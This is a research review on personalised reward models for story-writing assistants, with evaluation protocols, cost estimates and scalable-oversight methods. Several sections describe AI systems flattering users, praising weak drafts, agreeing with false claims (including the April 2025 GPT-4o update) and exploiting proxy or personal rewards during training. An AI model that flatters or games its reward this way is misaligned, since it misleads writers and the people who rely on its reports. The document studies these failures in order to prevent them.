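People who asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. How they rated the seven qualities relative to one another did not predict the weight they gave length. A story-writing assistant would therefore probably learn more from asking about concrete preferences, such as length, dialogue or endings, than from asking how much a reader values originality.

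Even so, personal information barely improved predictions. A pooled model correctly ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs. Adding comments from the person's other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any kind of personal information. Switching to a stronger model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

People did differ, however. On the scale that Chen and colleagues used, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable part of that weight had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half. The personal model in *PRISM-X* learned from the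 same dataset, so the best explanation for its small lead is probably that the differences exist but the data is too sparse to show who has which taste.

Stated preferences may have similar limits in creative work. In *LiteraryTaste*, 60 readers described their reading preferences and then chose between the two creative texts in each of 100 pairs. The descriptions were of limited use for modelling their choices.

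### A protocol for a story-writing assistant

These studies suggest the following test, in which readers judge stories written at their own request.

1. **Collect judgements.** Each reader compares 30 pairs of drafts. They also answer a few concrete questions, such as how long a story should be and whether its ending should explain everything.
2. **Train the rewards.** The developer trains a personal reward and a pooled reward on the same judgements, starting from the same model.
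3. **Choose the drafts.** Each reader makes four new requests. For each one, the same story model writes 16 drafts of similar length, and three rewards each choose one: the reader's own, the pooled one, and that of another participant picked at random. If two rewards choose the same draft, the comparison between them is a tie.
4. **Ask the reader.** The reader ranks the three drafts without knowing which reward chose them. The order on the page is random.
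5. **Ask again.** A week later, the reader ranks one of the sets a second time, which shows how consistent their verdicts are.
6. **Check any stand-in.** An LLM judge ranks the same drafts. The developer uses it in later tests only if it agrees with individual readers almost as often as they agree with themselves.

The developer should decide before the test how to handle failed drafts, since that choice changed the size of the lead in *PRISM-X*. Adding a fourth draft, chosen by the pooled reward with the reader's concrete answers in its prompt, would show whether learning someone's taste works better than asking about it.

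The number of readers depends mostly on how large an effect the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

comparisons = 7.84 × 0.25 / (win rate − 0.5)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of an even choice between two drafts. The calculation treats every comparison as independent, but four verdicts from one reader tend to be similar. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test needs 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many comparisons.

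| True win rate of the personal draft | Independent comparisons | Readers with four requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 6,370 |
| 54% | 1,225 | about 400 |
| 55% | 784 | 255 |
| 60% | 196 | 64 |

Each reader ranks the personal draft against both the pooled draft and a draft made with someone else's reward, so the table applies to each comparison. A developer who requires the personal draft to win both needs somewhat more readers.

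The ratings in *PRISM-X* confirm that small effects are hard to detect. The difference between one person's ratings of any two models had a standard deviation of about 31 points. Reliably detecting a 1.46-point lead would therefore take about 3,500 comparisons, but the study had about 2,100.

At four minutes a draft, a reader needs 48 minutes for the twelve new stories and four hours for the 30 training pairs. For a win rate of 55%, the 255 readers would spend about 1,220 hours, which would cost £14,700 at the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid. More than four fifths of that would pay for the training judgements. For a win rate of 51%, the cost would be about £370,000, so a developer should first decide whether such a small improvement is worth having.

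## Preventing a personal reward from favouring flattery and errors

A user can honestly prefer a personalised output in a blind test even if it leaves them worse off. When people read a story for pleasure, their preference largely determines whether it was good. But people also ask creative AI for its opinion of their own work, and the most pleasing answer may be false. A reward learned from one person's choices favours whatever that person liked, regardless of why they liked it.

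Personal rewards are easy to game partly because they are fitted to so little data. When over-optimisation sets in depends partly on the amount of preference data, according to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a reader's five favourite drafts all happen to open with the weather, a reward fitted to thirty of that reader's picks may favour weather. In a pooled reward, thousands of other people's picks would mostly outweigh that coincidence. Cai and colleagues warn that limited, narrow feedback can make this kind of gaming worse for personal rewards.

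More picks from the same person would not solve the other problem, which is that the person judging the output is also the one it pleases. Unlike an outside annotator, a novelist has a stake in whether their own novel is any good.

### How choosing the best reply amplifies flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They study replies that endorse a user's false belief, and the same mathematics applies to a novelist who submits a weak chapter and says it is ready to publish. Suppose the assistant's possible replies fall into three kinds, and a reward learned from the novelist's past choices scores them as follows:

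| Reply | Share of the assistant's replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 80% | 2 |
| Bland praise | 15% | 1 |
| Detailed, enthusiastic praise | 5% | 3 |

The reward can favour praise even though criticism scores 2 and praise averages only 1.5. If the assistant writes two replies and shows the one with the higher score, the share of praise falls from 20% to 12%. But the share is 19% with four replies, 34% with eight and 56% with sixteen. The more replies the assistant writes, the more likely it is that one of them contains the rare enthusiastic praise that scores higher than everything else.

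In general, if no two replies tie, best-of-N selection multiplies a reply's original probability by

N × U^(N−1)

where U is the share of the assistant's replies that score no higher. With N at 16, a reply at the 95th percentile becomes 7.4 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Flattery therefore increases if flattering replies are over-represented among the very highest scores, whatever their average. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Average scores decide the direction when training is light, but a few extreme scores can reverse it when training is heavy.

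Ordinary accuracy checks can miss a reward that favours bad output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the worst output has the highest score but makes up only 2% of what the model writes, so the reward still correlates with quality across the model's usual output.

Selection only amplifies a bias already in the reward, which comes from people's choices between flattering and honest replies. In the Bradley–Terry model, if someone picks the flattering reply in 60% of such pairs, flattering replies score about 0.4 higher than honest ones. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies, because that person may share the reply's mistake. If they are right, personal rewards are especially exposed, since the same person normally writes the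 requests and judges the replies.

Researchers measured how often public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so preference training does not always produce sycophancy.

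The researchers also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example, training with the distance penalty τ at 0.5 would raise the share of praise from 20% to 33%. Subtracting 0.33 from the score of every flattering reply would keep it at 20%. The same penalty would not change the result of best-of-16 selection, because enthusiastic praise would still score 2.67 and criticism only 2. The method needs a reliable way to detect undeserved agreement, and the researchers do not test the penalty in training.

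### From preference data to user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the sources of sycophancy at three points between data collection and use. It counts agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

In three datasets of human choices, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one did more often than it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Arena's site and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties, where both replies agreed with the user equally, were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

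The difference varied most between datasets for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. It was 23.4 points on Arena's site, where people vote on replies to their own messages, 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study diverse values. This order fits the conjecture about people who judge replies to their own requests, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

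In the second experiment, the researchers chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. After 1,000 training steps, small models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. However, the researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

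Fourteen models replied to 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person to tempt the model into agreement. The researchers varied what the model read beforehand, and personalisation had the largest effect.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
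| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

Giving a model the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the models must have been responding to the match between the profile and the message. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a factual check.

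Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is probably smaller for real users, whose preferences are less obvious than those of invented people. The grader, a language model, matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of a test set, but all its errors were false alarms, so the absolute rates are probably too high. It also needs a reference answer, so it can't grade questions of taste. None of the experiments trained a reward on one person's choices. The nearest evidence comes from *PRISM-X*, where the personal and pooled models both flattered users more than the untuned models.

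### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

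The model scored well on OpenAI's evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over such concerns even when user tests look good.

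In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promises more personalisation, so that users can change behaviour they dislike. That would help people who dislike flattery, but those who enjoy it could ask for more of it.

The ratings in this case came from many users, so averaging across people does not remove a bias that many of them share. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites another project where training on users' positive reactions brought both real gains and pressure towards gaming the reward. The paper's own method predicts several named behaviours instead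 of a single reaction, so a developer can see which one the model is exploiting.

### Praise for weak drafts and repetition of a liked style

In creative work, flattery often takes the form of praise for a weak draft. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as excessive if it exceeds what the quality of the work and the person's expected ability justify. By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. The rates were much higher for moral reasoning than for mathematics or chemistry. The study did not include stories, but it did include empty statements that sound profound, such as "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," which Claude described as having a "poetic, contemplative quality."

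Praise also varied too little to be informative. The contributions that deserved the most praise deserved nearly 200 times as much as those that deserved the least, but GPT-5.4 gave them only about four times as much. Adding "What do you think?", the kind of question writers ask when they want feedback, raised the rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B.

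Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested feedback on very short stories, three quarters of which they had deliberately damaged by swapping sentences, deleting one, or translating the text back and forth. Of the stories GPT-4 called perfect, 60% were damaged. The models are old and may simply have missed the damage, but undeserved praise misleads the writer either way.

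When the assistant writes the story itself, the equivalent risk is that it keeps repeating something the user once liked. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text among the typical results of training too hard on an imperfect reward. A reader who picked the sparer draft three times may get sparer and sparer stories, until they leave out the characters' thoughts entirely. Image generation can have the same problem. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes that less accurate reward models are easier to exploit through superficial features, and a reward fitted to 15 ratings is unlikely to be very accurate.

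### TIGER: one researcher's taste, with quality checks

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds several safeguards into a system that learns one researcher's taste and proposes research ideas to match. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas written for 400 real requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train a small language model to write ideas for that rater.

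Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, so that confident or promotional wording earns nothing. A quality judge, also a language model, marks the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward is

taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Each quality penalty is (4 − mark)/4. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and rises to 2 points at 4,000. Suppose an idea has a taste score of 4.5 and full marks except for a 2 on significance. It loses 0.5 for significance and, if it is 3,000 characters long, another point for length, leaving 3.0. A concise idea with full marks and a taste score of 4.0 would score higher.

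The table shows how often each rater preferred ideas from the model trained on their taste to ideas from GPT-4.1.

| Rater | Preferred TIGER's idea |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52 of 76 (68.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 76 (56.6%) |
| PhD researcher 1 | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
| PhD researcher 2 | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |

The two researchers together preferred TIGER's ideas in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could still be chance. The evidence for personalisation is stronger for the language models, which chose ideas made for another model over ideas made for them at most 36.7% of the time. The researchers did not take this test. Their tastes also overlapped a good deal. The reward model trained on the second researcher's ratings ordered 74.7% of the first researcher's pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for the model trained on the first researcher's own ratings.

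To see what each safeguard contributed, the team removed one part of the reward at a time and had Terra compare the result with the full system. Terra preferred the full system in 90.8% of comparisons with the version lacking a quality judge, 67.1% with the version lacking a taste reward, and 59.2% with the version lacking neutral rewriting. Removing the quality judge therefore did much more harm than removing the taste reward. The benefit of neutral rewriting is within the margin of error.

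A story-writing system could copy TIGER's quality checks but not its neutral rewriting, because in fiction the wording is much of what a reader likes or dislikes. Neutral rewriting would still suit outlines, pitches and feedback on drafts. TIGER also used 2,000 ratings per person, far more than most users will provide.

### Fresh judgements and a shared floor

TIGER's reward models stayed fixed while the idea generators trained, and nobody gave new judgements. This saves the researcher's time, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that preference training is safer when the comparisons cover the outputs that the trained model is likely to produce. A developer can pause training a few times, ask the user to compare new drafts with earlier ones, and refit the reward. If the new drafts are no better or worse, the user will prefer the earlier one in all five comparisons only 3%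 of the time, so that result is a good reason to stop training. However, five comparisons will miss a gradual decline.

Fresh judgements can correct a style that has become exaggerated, but they do little against flattery, because someone who enjoyed it before will probably enjoy it again. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their blind spots. For feedback on a manuscript, it would be better to ask the writer a week later which comments led to useful changes, or to ask a second reader whether the criticism was fair.

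The other safeguard is a floor, a set of shared checks that every output must pass before the personal reward counts. An output that fails a check gets the lowest score, however much the user would like it. In TIGER, by contrast, an idea that invents a gap in the literature loses at most one point for faithfulness, and a large enough gain in taste can offset that penalty. Training raised average taste scores by 0.57 to 1.13 points, so gains of that size are possible.

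Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible minimum standard for criticism. They trained reward models on human ratings of whether feedback identifies the story's biggest problem, is specific to that story, and would improve it if followed, with no reward for pleasing the writer. Models trained on the average of the three scores gave feedback that people and LLM judges preferred to that of strong baselines, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reward model for identifying the biggest problem was the weakest of the three. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with human ratings, so a developer should not rely on it alone.

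An imperfect floor also becomes less effective as the system chooses from more replies. If a check catches nine in ten of the enthusiastic replies in the earlier example, best-of-16 selection shows the novelist undeserved praise 8% of the time instead of 56%. With 256 replies, the figure rises to 72%, because the check will probably miss at least one enthusiastic reply. The developer therefore has to limit how hard the system searches for a high personal score. The checks should also run on a separate model that the user's choices cannot alter, since personalising a reward model lowered its accuracy on safety tests in Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight methods.

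### What to personalise and what to keep the same

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper from June 2026, proposes a limit on personalisation. It argues that pooled rewards serve an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. The paper claims that personalisation helps these users without making anyone else worse off.

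That is too optimistic, because personal rewards learn from less data and have so far improved only slightly on pooled ones with real users. The paper answers several other objections. To the worry that people's preferences are unstable, it replies that some are stable, such as communication style, and that systems should model the rest according to context. It accepts that a detailed profile could help a system manipulate its user, but argues that imposing majority preferences on everyone is manipulation too. This reply is weak, since a pooled model doesn't know which arguments work on a particular person. The paper's better answer is to limit what a system may personalise:

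| Category | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable people, emotional situations | Personalisation could reinforce harmful patterns |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others | The effects reach beyond the user, or errors are dangerous |

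The safeguards include telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. In creative work, the standard of factual accuracy has to apply only to what the assistant says in its own voice, because a narrator may lie or be wrong.

It makes sense to personalise the tone of an honest verdict on someone's draft but keep its substance the same for everyone. The verdict mainly affects the writer, which is a reason to personalise it freely, but a writer who hears only pleasant verdicts can't use them to improve the draft.

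### Two novelists with the same manuscript

Suppose two novelists submit identical manuscripts, in which a lighthouse keeper burns a letter in chapter two and reads it aloud in chapter nine. One novelist has asked for harsh criticism and the other for encouragement.

Both novelists need to hear about the letter first, because it is a plain contradiction and ruins the climax. The assistant might tell the first, "She burned this letter in chapter two. Your climax is impossible." It might tell the second, "The reading in chapter nine is worth protecting, so let's find a way for the letter to survive chapter two." The encouraging version can mention other real strengths and leave smaller problems for later. If the second novelist also says they are close to giving up writing, the request falls into the middle category. The assistant can then be gentler and say openly that it is holding back minor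 criticisms, but it should not call the book finished.

The novelist who wants harshness can be flattered too, because someone proud of taking criticism well may reward severity for its own sake. A personal reward would then favour invented faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat strongly challenging a valid claim as an error in itself, and a minimum standard shared by all users should do the same. That standard should not settle questions of taste, such as whether the prose is too ornate, where the assistant can say that readers will differ.

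A developer can test the split by reversing TIGER's arrangement. The personal reward scores each reply as written, because it should learn tone. A second model then rewrites both replies in neutral language, and the shared checks compare the rewritten versions. Both versions should name the same main problem and give the same answer on whether the manuscript is ready to send to an agent. If only the encouraged novelist's reply says the manuscript is ready, the personal reward has changed the verdict as well as the tone.

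## Supervising creative work that its user cannot fully check

A 100,000-word novel takes six hours and 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Comparing two drafts takes more than 13 hours, and thirty comparisons take 400 hours. The person who asked for the novel is the best judge of whether they like it, but they can't read enough drafts to train the system that writes them.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues illustrated this problem with an agent trained to write a fantasy novel, where the user would have to read each novel in full before giving it a reward. They proposed giving the user AI assistants that summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. The user would then use these reports to judge the novel.

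### Recursive reward modelling

The method is called recursive reward modelling because the assistants learn their jobs in the same way as the writing agent. For the novel, it could work like this:

1. The user trains the assistants. To train the one that summarises, they read a chapter, compare two summaries of it and pick the better one. These picks train the assistant through a reward model.
2. The writing agent produces several drafts of the novel. The assistants report on each draft, and the user compares the drafts mainly from the reports.
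3. Another reward model learns from these comparisons and trains the writing agent.
4. The trained writing agent can become an assistant for a bigger job, such as judging plans for a ten-book series.

At each level, the user evaluates a new agent with help from agents they have already trained. This works only if judging a piece of work is easier than producing it, and if each assistant has a simpler task than the agent it helps to judge. The assistants' tasks in the example are clearly simpler, because each covers one aspect of the book and requires much less text, and most educated people could do it.

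The list of checks must be exhaustive, because the writing agent may change any neglected aspect arbitrarily. If no assistant reports on dialogue, the dialogue can get worse while every reported aspect improves. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for omissions. They leave open whether errors accumulate, with a small mistake by an assistant leading to a larger one in the agent it helps to train.

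It hardly matters whose preferences some of the assistants follow. Nearly everyone wants the same thing from a spelling check, for example, but an assistant that assesses how well prose flows must apply somebody's taste.

### Which checks every user can share

| Assistant's task | Can all users share it? | What depends on taste |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Yes | Dialect and deliberate rule-breaking |
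| Continuity | Mostly | Contradictions the author intended |
| Plot summary | Partly | Which details matter enough to include |
| Character development | Partly | Whether a change is convincing |
| Flow of the prose | No | Nearly everything |

Continuity is a good candidate for a shared check because people easily miss contradictions. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. Its checker, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of any contradiction it finds. It found 55% of the planted errors, while two professional web novelists found an average of about 14%. But the novelists were paid $1 a story and finished all 200 in two days, which is about six minutes per story if they worked ten hours a day. A careful editor would probably find far more errors,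 though someone reading for pleasure may not.

The quotations help with oversight. If the checker reports that a letter burnt in chapter two reappears in chapter nine, the user can confirm this by reading the two quoted sentences, without rereading the chapters in between. About 12% of the checker's reports did not match a planted error, although some of these may have described real errors that nobody planted.

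A checker that finds 55% of errors can't show that a novel is consistent. If a draft has ten contradictions and the writing agent fixes every one that the checker reports, four or five will remain, and running the same checker again will probably find few of them. The user may then wrongly believe that the novel is consistent.

Some errors are also harder to find one chapter at a time. In the stories that Li and colleagues analysed, contradictory statements about geography were on average 31% of the story's length apart, compared with 5% for slips in narrative perspective. Checking each chapter separately can catch most slips in perspective, but checking geography and dates requires comparisons across the whole book. A developer could apply Wan and Chen's check of a story's last 10,000 words to every 10,000-word stretch, using all the earlier text as evidence. A 100,000-word novel would need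 about ten passes.

Even a continuity checker can reflect taste. This one also looks for shifts in tone, and its instructions give the example of a man slipping on a banana peel at a solemn funeral, which could be the best scene in a comic novel. The checker found 35% of the planted errors in the category that includes tone and style, compared with at least 57% in every other category. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending.

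A plot summary can be accurate and still omit what a particular reader cares about. If a novel's lighthouse keeper never mentions her brother, one reader may find that silence the most moving thing in the book, but a summary of events will probably leave it out. Summaries also lose plain facts. Wan and Chen explain that when a system rewrites a running summary after every chapter, it drops details that seemed minor but matter later, and exact facts can change between versions. Their agent keeps an itemised record instead. In stories of about 10,000 words, it made 6.4 continuity errors per 10,000 words with one language model, compared with 9.2 for a running summary. With another model, the two methods were about equal.

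In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) tested how well language models can judge real novels from summaries. They collected 600 recent novels with their average ratings on the book site Goodreads, and used 150 for testing. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's overall scores matched readers' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau.

| How GPT-4o judged the novel | Correlation with readers' ratings |
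|---|---|
| Whole book at once (shorter novels only) | 0.06 |
| Chapter by chapter, then averaged | 0.15 |
| One opinion, updated after each chapter | 0.11 |
| Plot summary, character analysis and excerpts | 0.13 |

GPT-4o put only about 58% of pairs of novels in the same order as readers did, a correlation of 0.15. A small model trained on 176,000 reader reviews reached 64%, a correlation of 0.28. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason not to let an assistant decide whether a novel is good.

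The summaries seem to have preserved the plot better than the prose. GPT-4o's plot scores predicted readers' overall ratings about equally well when based on summaries (0.15) or chapters (0.14). Its writing scores predicted them less well when based on summaries (0.05) than on chapters (0.10), even though the summaries included excerpts. With 150 novels, that difference could be due to chance, and two of the six models showed the opposite. The ratings are also averages over many readers, and Yang and Jin leave the evaluation of individual tastes to future work.

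Users can't rely on an assistant to correctly apply a written description of their taste. Spangher and colleagues found that language models can already convey concepts to one another when the concepts depend on local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Concepts that depend on the whole text, such as whether a fictional world is coherent, may need stronger models. Even adding examples to the instructions helped little with concepts such as "comic voice". An assistant that judges prose for one reader therefore probably has to be trained on that reader's judgements, which fits the finding that written criteria miss much of what readers reward in fiction.

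### Learning to write from an expert's critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied work that an expert can judge but that a model produces faster than the expert can read. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics.

The expert was another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the results include no human judgements. Its instructions specified a taste for logical coherence and technical skill and a dislike of clichés, explicit philosophising and overwrought prose, but no preferences about themes. It wrote a detailed critique of each story, then scored the story from 0 to 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

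To find the greatest possible gain, the researchers had the expert score every story during training. This took roughly 150,000 scored stories, judging by the ratios in the paper, and raised the average score by 39 points. The researchers stopped there because further training made the stories too similar. They measured every method that used less expert scoring by the share of those 39 points it recovered.

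The cheapest method replaced the expert with a proxy, a second copy of Qwen3-8B that graded stories using the expert's instructions. A written description of the expert's taste was not enough for such a weak judge, and the method recovered only 8% of the gain, or about 3 points. The expert's scores for the stories rose at first but fell within a few hundred training steps as the story model exploited the proxy's mistakes. To find the peak that gave the 8%, the researchers still needed the expert to grade samples every 50 to 100 steps.

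In the better methods, the expert repeatedly critiqued the model's latest stories during training, and the researchers used these critiques to update the proxy before training continued.

In one version, Claude compared the expert's and the proxy's gradings of ten stories and wrote a rubric to bring the proxy closer to the expert. The researchers generated 20 rubrics in this way, tested them against the expert's scores on 800 stories, and combined the best three to update the proxy. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded another 100 stories to check whether quality had fallen. The method recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert samples, most of them used to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Nearly all the improvement came from the first round of rubrics.

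Another version fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The lightest setting used 3,000 samples at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. It recovered about 80% of the gain with as little as a twentieth of the samples direct training used. The heaviest setting recovered the full gain with about a third of the samples.

| Source of the reward | Expert samples | Share of the possible gain | Time for a person at five minutes each |
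|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's instructions | Only to decide when to stop | 8% | – |
| Proxy with refreshed rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% | 250 hours |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, lightest setting | About 7,500 | About 80% | 625 hours |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, heaviest setting | About 50,000 | 100% | 4,200 hours |
| Expert scores every story | About 150,000 | 100% | 12,500 hours |

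The expert's critiques were more useful than its scores. A proxy trained only on scores began to fail within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the heaviest setting. A proxy trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both critiques and scores. If this also holds for people, a story-writing assistant should ask users to explain what they liked and disliked instead of asking for a score.

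The choice of stories the expert critiqued also mattered. When the researchers restarted training from the beginning, proxies that learned from later stories recovered the full gain, but one that learned only from the untrained model's stories did not. A user's early comments may therefore become a poor guide as the model's writing changes.

Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned AI research experiments. Its unrefreshed proxy recovered 39% of the possible gain, and rubrics did no better, while fine-tuning recovered all of it with a tenth of the samples. A stronger proxy may need less help, so users might have to write fewer critiques with current models. However, they ran each method only once or twice, and a real person may be less consistent than Claude.

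### The cost for one user

A person would need 250 hours, more than six full working weeks, to read and critique the rubric method's 3,000 samples at five minutes each. That pace is optimistic, because reading a 1,000-word story takes four minutes, which leaves one for the critique. At the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid, this would cost £3,000 per user for about a third of the possible improvement.

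In ten hours, a user can write 120 critiques, only 4% of that total. They could write the ten critiques needed for a rubric in 50 minutes, but would have no good way to tell which rubric matched their taste or when the story model had begun to exploit it. Fine-tuning the proxy on a few critiques could be even worse, because in Ye and Benton's story experiment, a small number of samples reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert and only larger numbers increased it.

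Language models could imitate the user and write the missing critiques, but simulated users have so far been poor at predicting what individuals prefer. It would be better to divide the work among many users. If 1,000 users wrote the 7,500 critiques for the lightest fine-tuning setting, each would write seven or eight, which would take less than 40 minutes. These critiques could train a common judge that can assess stories competently, and each user's further comments would only have to show where their taste differs. This is an inference from separate results on critiques and personal weights, and nobody has yet shown that critiques from people with conflicting tastes can train such a judge.

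Sharing and assistants both matter more for longer works. Reading 3,000 novels would take 20,000 hours. If assistants reduced each one to a ten-minute report, judging all 3,000 novels would still take 500 hours.

### Debate without a correct answer

Debate is another proposed way to supervise work that people can't easily check. In Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' 2018 version, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

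Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a single adviser's case for one answer did not help. The study includes 507 human judgements in total, but these two percentages fit a group of about 92. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

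*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems whose solutions a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit. The method has not been tested on work that is harder to check, such as creative writing.

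In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models cooperate instead of debating. The models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. On difficult exam questions, weaker AI judges were 62.1% accurate with this method, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate.

All three studies measure accuracy by comparing the judge's verdict with a known answer, but questions of taste have no answer that is right for everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 readers want the lighthouse novel to leave the letter unexplained, and a debate persuades the other 40 to choose that ending. Agreement with the majority rises from 60% to 100%, but 40 people may get a book they like less. Two models that agree on the better ending may simply have the same taste. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among several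 human judges raised accuracy to 65.3%, but voting helps only when everyone is looking for the same answer.

A question about one user's taste has an answer, which is what that user would think after reading both versions. But nobody knows it until the user has read them, and by then the debate is no longer needed. Debate could also change the answer. If a debater points out a theme the user had missed, the user may come to like the book more, and it is hard to say whether they have been misled or have learned to read it better.

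Researchers could test this directly with short stories. Readers would choose between two stories using only a debate or the assistants' reports, then read both stories and choose again. The share of matching choices would show how well the debate or reports replace reading. Some readers should repeat the second choice a week later to show how consistent their choices are. This test is a suggestion based on the oversight experiments, none of which used it.

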